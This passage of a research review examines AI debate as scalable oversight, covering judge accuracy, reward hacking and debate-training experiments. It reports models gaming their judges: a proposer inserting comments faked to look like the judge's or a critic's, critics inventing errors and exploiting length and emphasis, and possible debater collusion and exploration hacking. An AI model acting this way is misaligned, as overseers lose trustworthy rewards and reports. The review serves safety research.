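With weaker models, Elasky and Nakasako had found mostly negative results in February 2026. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and judges who saw only the answers did as well or better in nearly every condition. In one format, each of two models defended its own program, and the judge could accept both or neither. When both programs were wrong, GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 11% after debate and 62% after consultancy.

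The May paper attributes the worst of these results to flaws in the coding benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs returned ten days, but the test expected nine, so a judge that accepted these sensible programs was marked wrong. Faulty tests can't explain the results on logic puzzles, where showing the judge only the answers also worked as well as the best other format. Both sets of results might have occurred because the judges were too weak to check a criticism.

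Elasky and colleagues recommend that a supervisor run an audit before using debate on a new kind of task. The supervisor would take a small sample with known answers, compare the critic's verdicts with those of an answer-only judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. Even a small sample with known answers may be hard to find for research proposals and long-term plans, where supervisors most need help.

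## Does a loss at judging matter if debate is used to train models?

Most of the experiments described so far used debaters with no training in debate, although Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models. Supporters can therefore reply that a fall in the judge's accuracy matters only if it produces a worse model. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and rewards can teach a model to be right even if many of them are mistaken.

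### Why accuracy is only a proxy

The theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only after training has brought the debaters to an equilibrium, in which neither can win more often by changing how it argues. Models that are only instructed to debate haven't reached that equilibrium, so, as Kenton and colleagues said of their 2024 results, the judge's accuracy with them is a proxy for what training would achieve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, one of the few experiments that did train debaters, found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters learned.

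Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind. Once the model is in use, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, including what the critic wrote. They think it is acceptable for the critic to lie, as long as the pressure it creates makes the proposer's first answer correct.

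A judge's mistakes matter more if a model can learn to predict them. Suppose a judge reaches the wrong verdict at random on one question in five. A right answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so training still favors right answers. But if the judge accepts any solution written in a confident tone, a model can learn to use that tone and earn the reward whether or not its answer is right.

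Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, draw the same distinction. They outline the argument a developer could make that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps it that way while it is in use.
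4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The judge's mistakes threaten the second step. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases. They think good human judgements will be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. Judges who weigh arguments wrongly in predictable ways, as several did in the experiments described earlier, would reward a debater for misleading them.

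### How much more does the truth earn?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure this incentive directly instead of the judge's accuracy. They run each question twice, once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and calculate

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

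Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. A difference of zero means the model scores the same whether it argues for the true answer or the false one.

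Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the example of a judge who believes whatever a model says to show how accuracy can mislead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the model would have scored just as well by arguing for the wrong answer, so the score difference is zero.

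In a small experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, with stronger models as the debaters and advisers. The score was a version of the measure based on squared errors, which equals 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)) and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge-alone score is what a model would earn by agreeing with whatever the judge already believed.

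A procedure can do well on this measure and still make a capable judge less accurate. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so *p*(false) is 1 − *p*(true) and the measure depends only on how much probability the judge gives the truth. Accuracy depends only on whether that probability is above 50%. Take an invented judge who answers 100 questions:

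| | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions judged correctly | 90 | 86 |
| Probability given to the truth on those | 70% | 95% |
| Probability given to the truth on the others | 30% | 5% |
| Average score difference (logarithmic) | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| Average score difference (squared errors) | 0.64 | 1.30 |

With debate, this judge gets four fewer answers right, but the logarithmic score difference triples and the other score difference doubles, because the judge becomes much surer of its verdicts. Whether a model trained on these verdicts would improve depends on what it can learn. If it can only learn one policy for all questions, debate rewards honesty more. If it can tell which questions the judge gets wrong, it will answer 90 questions correctly under the lone judge and only 86 under debate. An average can obscure such questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future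 work also look at the worst score differences a procedure produces.

A critic who makes the judge too strict can have a similar effect. Suppose a lone judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, but with a critic it accepts 60% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 90% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 89.5% to 63%. But the gap between a right solution's chance of reward and a wrong one's grows from 35 to 50 percentage points, and the difference between their logarithmic scores rises from 0.46 to 1.79.

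Both examples assume that the judge keeps behaving the same way. The benchmark has the same limit, since its models argue for false answers only because they are instructed to. During training, the model changes, and the judge increasingly sees the kinds of solutions that have fooled it before.

### What happens to a judge working alone

The usual alternative to debate in training is answer-only judging. The judge's accuracy at the start of training is a poor baseline, because a model trained against that judge learns to produce solutions the judge wrongly accepts. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find and exploit flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless developers add a safeguard.

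In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (July 2026) measured how far this can go. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and repeated the cycle once. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using a format that left little room for reasoning.

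On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple limit:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

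The gap can't exceed the model's error rate, so a model that is usually right has little room to deceive its judge. When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

Stronger or more varied judges gave limited protection. The share of the model's wrong answers that Qwen3-14B, a larger judge, accepted rose from 57% to 77% without any further training. In one run, judges from three different developers unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Training against all three judges together raised that share to 73%.

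The original judge could solve 93% of these questions itself, so it was a capable judge. In a smaller test, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before deciding. When it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a proposed answer had influenced the judge's own calculation.

Zhou also had the judge solve each question without seeing the model's answer, and rewarded the model only if the two answers matched. Across three training runs, none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample earned the reward. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the model can't gain by being persuasive. For a capable judge, direct answering may be a safer source of reward than a debate or a verdict on the model's solution.

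The method requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a program can compare. When a much smaller model judged programs, writing its own solution first made its judgements worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method therefore offers little help on the problems for which supervisors most want debate. Zhou did not test debate and describes it as a separate mechanism, because a second model can point out the error.

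### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that mechanism in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a version of RLHF in which a model does the judging. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

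With the lone judge, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. Debate added a short critique for the judge to read. One model played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before penalties for format or length. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers, as an approximate upper limit on performance, but otherwise used those answers only to measure the results.

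To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right and *b* wrong solutions and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. The results on held-out problems were as follows:

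| Source of reward | Quality of the judge's verdicts | Peak accuracy of the model | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge | Fell steadily | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | Stable for much longer | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | No judge | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the lone judge and the true answers, or 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues pooled three training runs with the lone judge and four with debate. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

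They consider the difference after the peak more important than the 2 points. Without true answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, or know when to stop training. With the lone judge, rewards kept rising while accuracy declined. The proposer learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

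These results suggest comparing debate with a lone judge after a model has trained against that judge. A lone judge who does better than a debate judge at the start may do worse after this training. But debate training was slower and more expensive, and the gain in peak accuracy was small.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge's verdicts stayed most reliable in debates where the proposer gave a rebuttal, less reliable in debates without one, and least reliable when it judged alone. The model's accuracy followed the same order. A rebuttal had given no advantage with the standard judge, which is consistent with the small effect of rebuttals in most experiments on untrained debaters.

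### When a debater starts out trying to mislead

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was much lower at first, but training raised it to about the same peak as without the instruction, both with debate and with the lone judge. By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, which Kenton and colleagues suggest was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The judge's verdicts were again more reliable with debate than with the lone judge.

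They also instructed both sides to mislead the weakened judge. The critic had to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge believed many of them. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

This is the most direct evidence for the reply defending debate, because the judge did worse but the model it trained did not. The rewards help explain this result. A critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, so training did not discourage it from attacking correct ones. The proposer still did better when its solution was correct, as in the example of the judge who becomes too strict.

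Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test was mild. An instruction to give wrong answers is probably much easier to remove through training than a dishonest aim that a model has learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even in theory, debate rewards the truth only if both models try as hard as possible to win. Two models that already shared an aim could agree to fool the judge. A model might also avoid trying winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and have no reliable way to rule it out.

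### When the critic exploits the judge

Early in training, the critic in these experiments often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out some real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, when allowed 150 words, used bold type and emphatic language.

The positive result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Training was stable with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, but a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict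 them in some way.

They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments are hard to compare because the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, as it could already solve most of the problems. Both show that a proposer can improve while its critic misleads the judge, but they differ on whether the judge's verdicts remain reliable during training.

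It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer gave no advantage over the judge alone, but Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. It imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Its main tests covered only 28 questions, and this method optimises the models less than full training does, so a trained critic may become useful only when a proposer has learned to beat an untrained one.

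A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the true answers, and it learned to do this fairly well. Another critic, trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

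Changing the debate rules may not solve these problems either. Buhl and colleagues base their argument on prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Its designers want to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in this format on long-context tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

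All these training experiments used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a model was winning without being right. Kenton and colleagues warn that on tasks no program can check, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on such tasks and using a more powerful judge that isn't involved in the training to estimate whether the answers are really improving.
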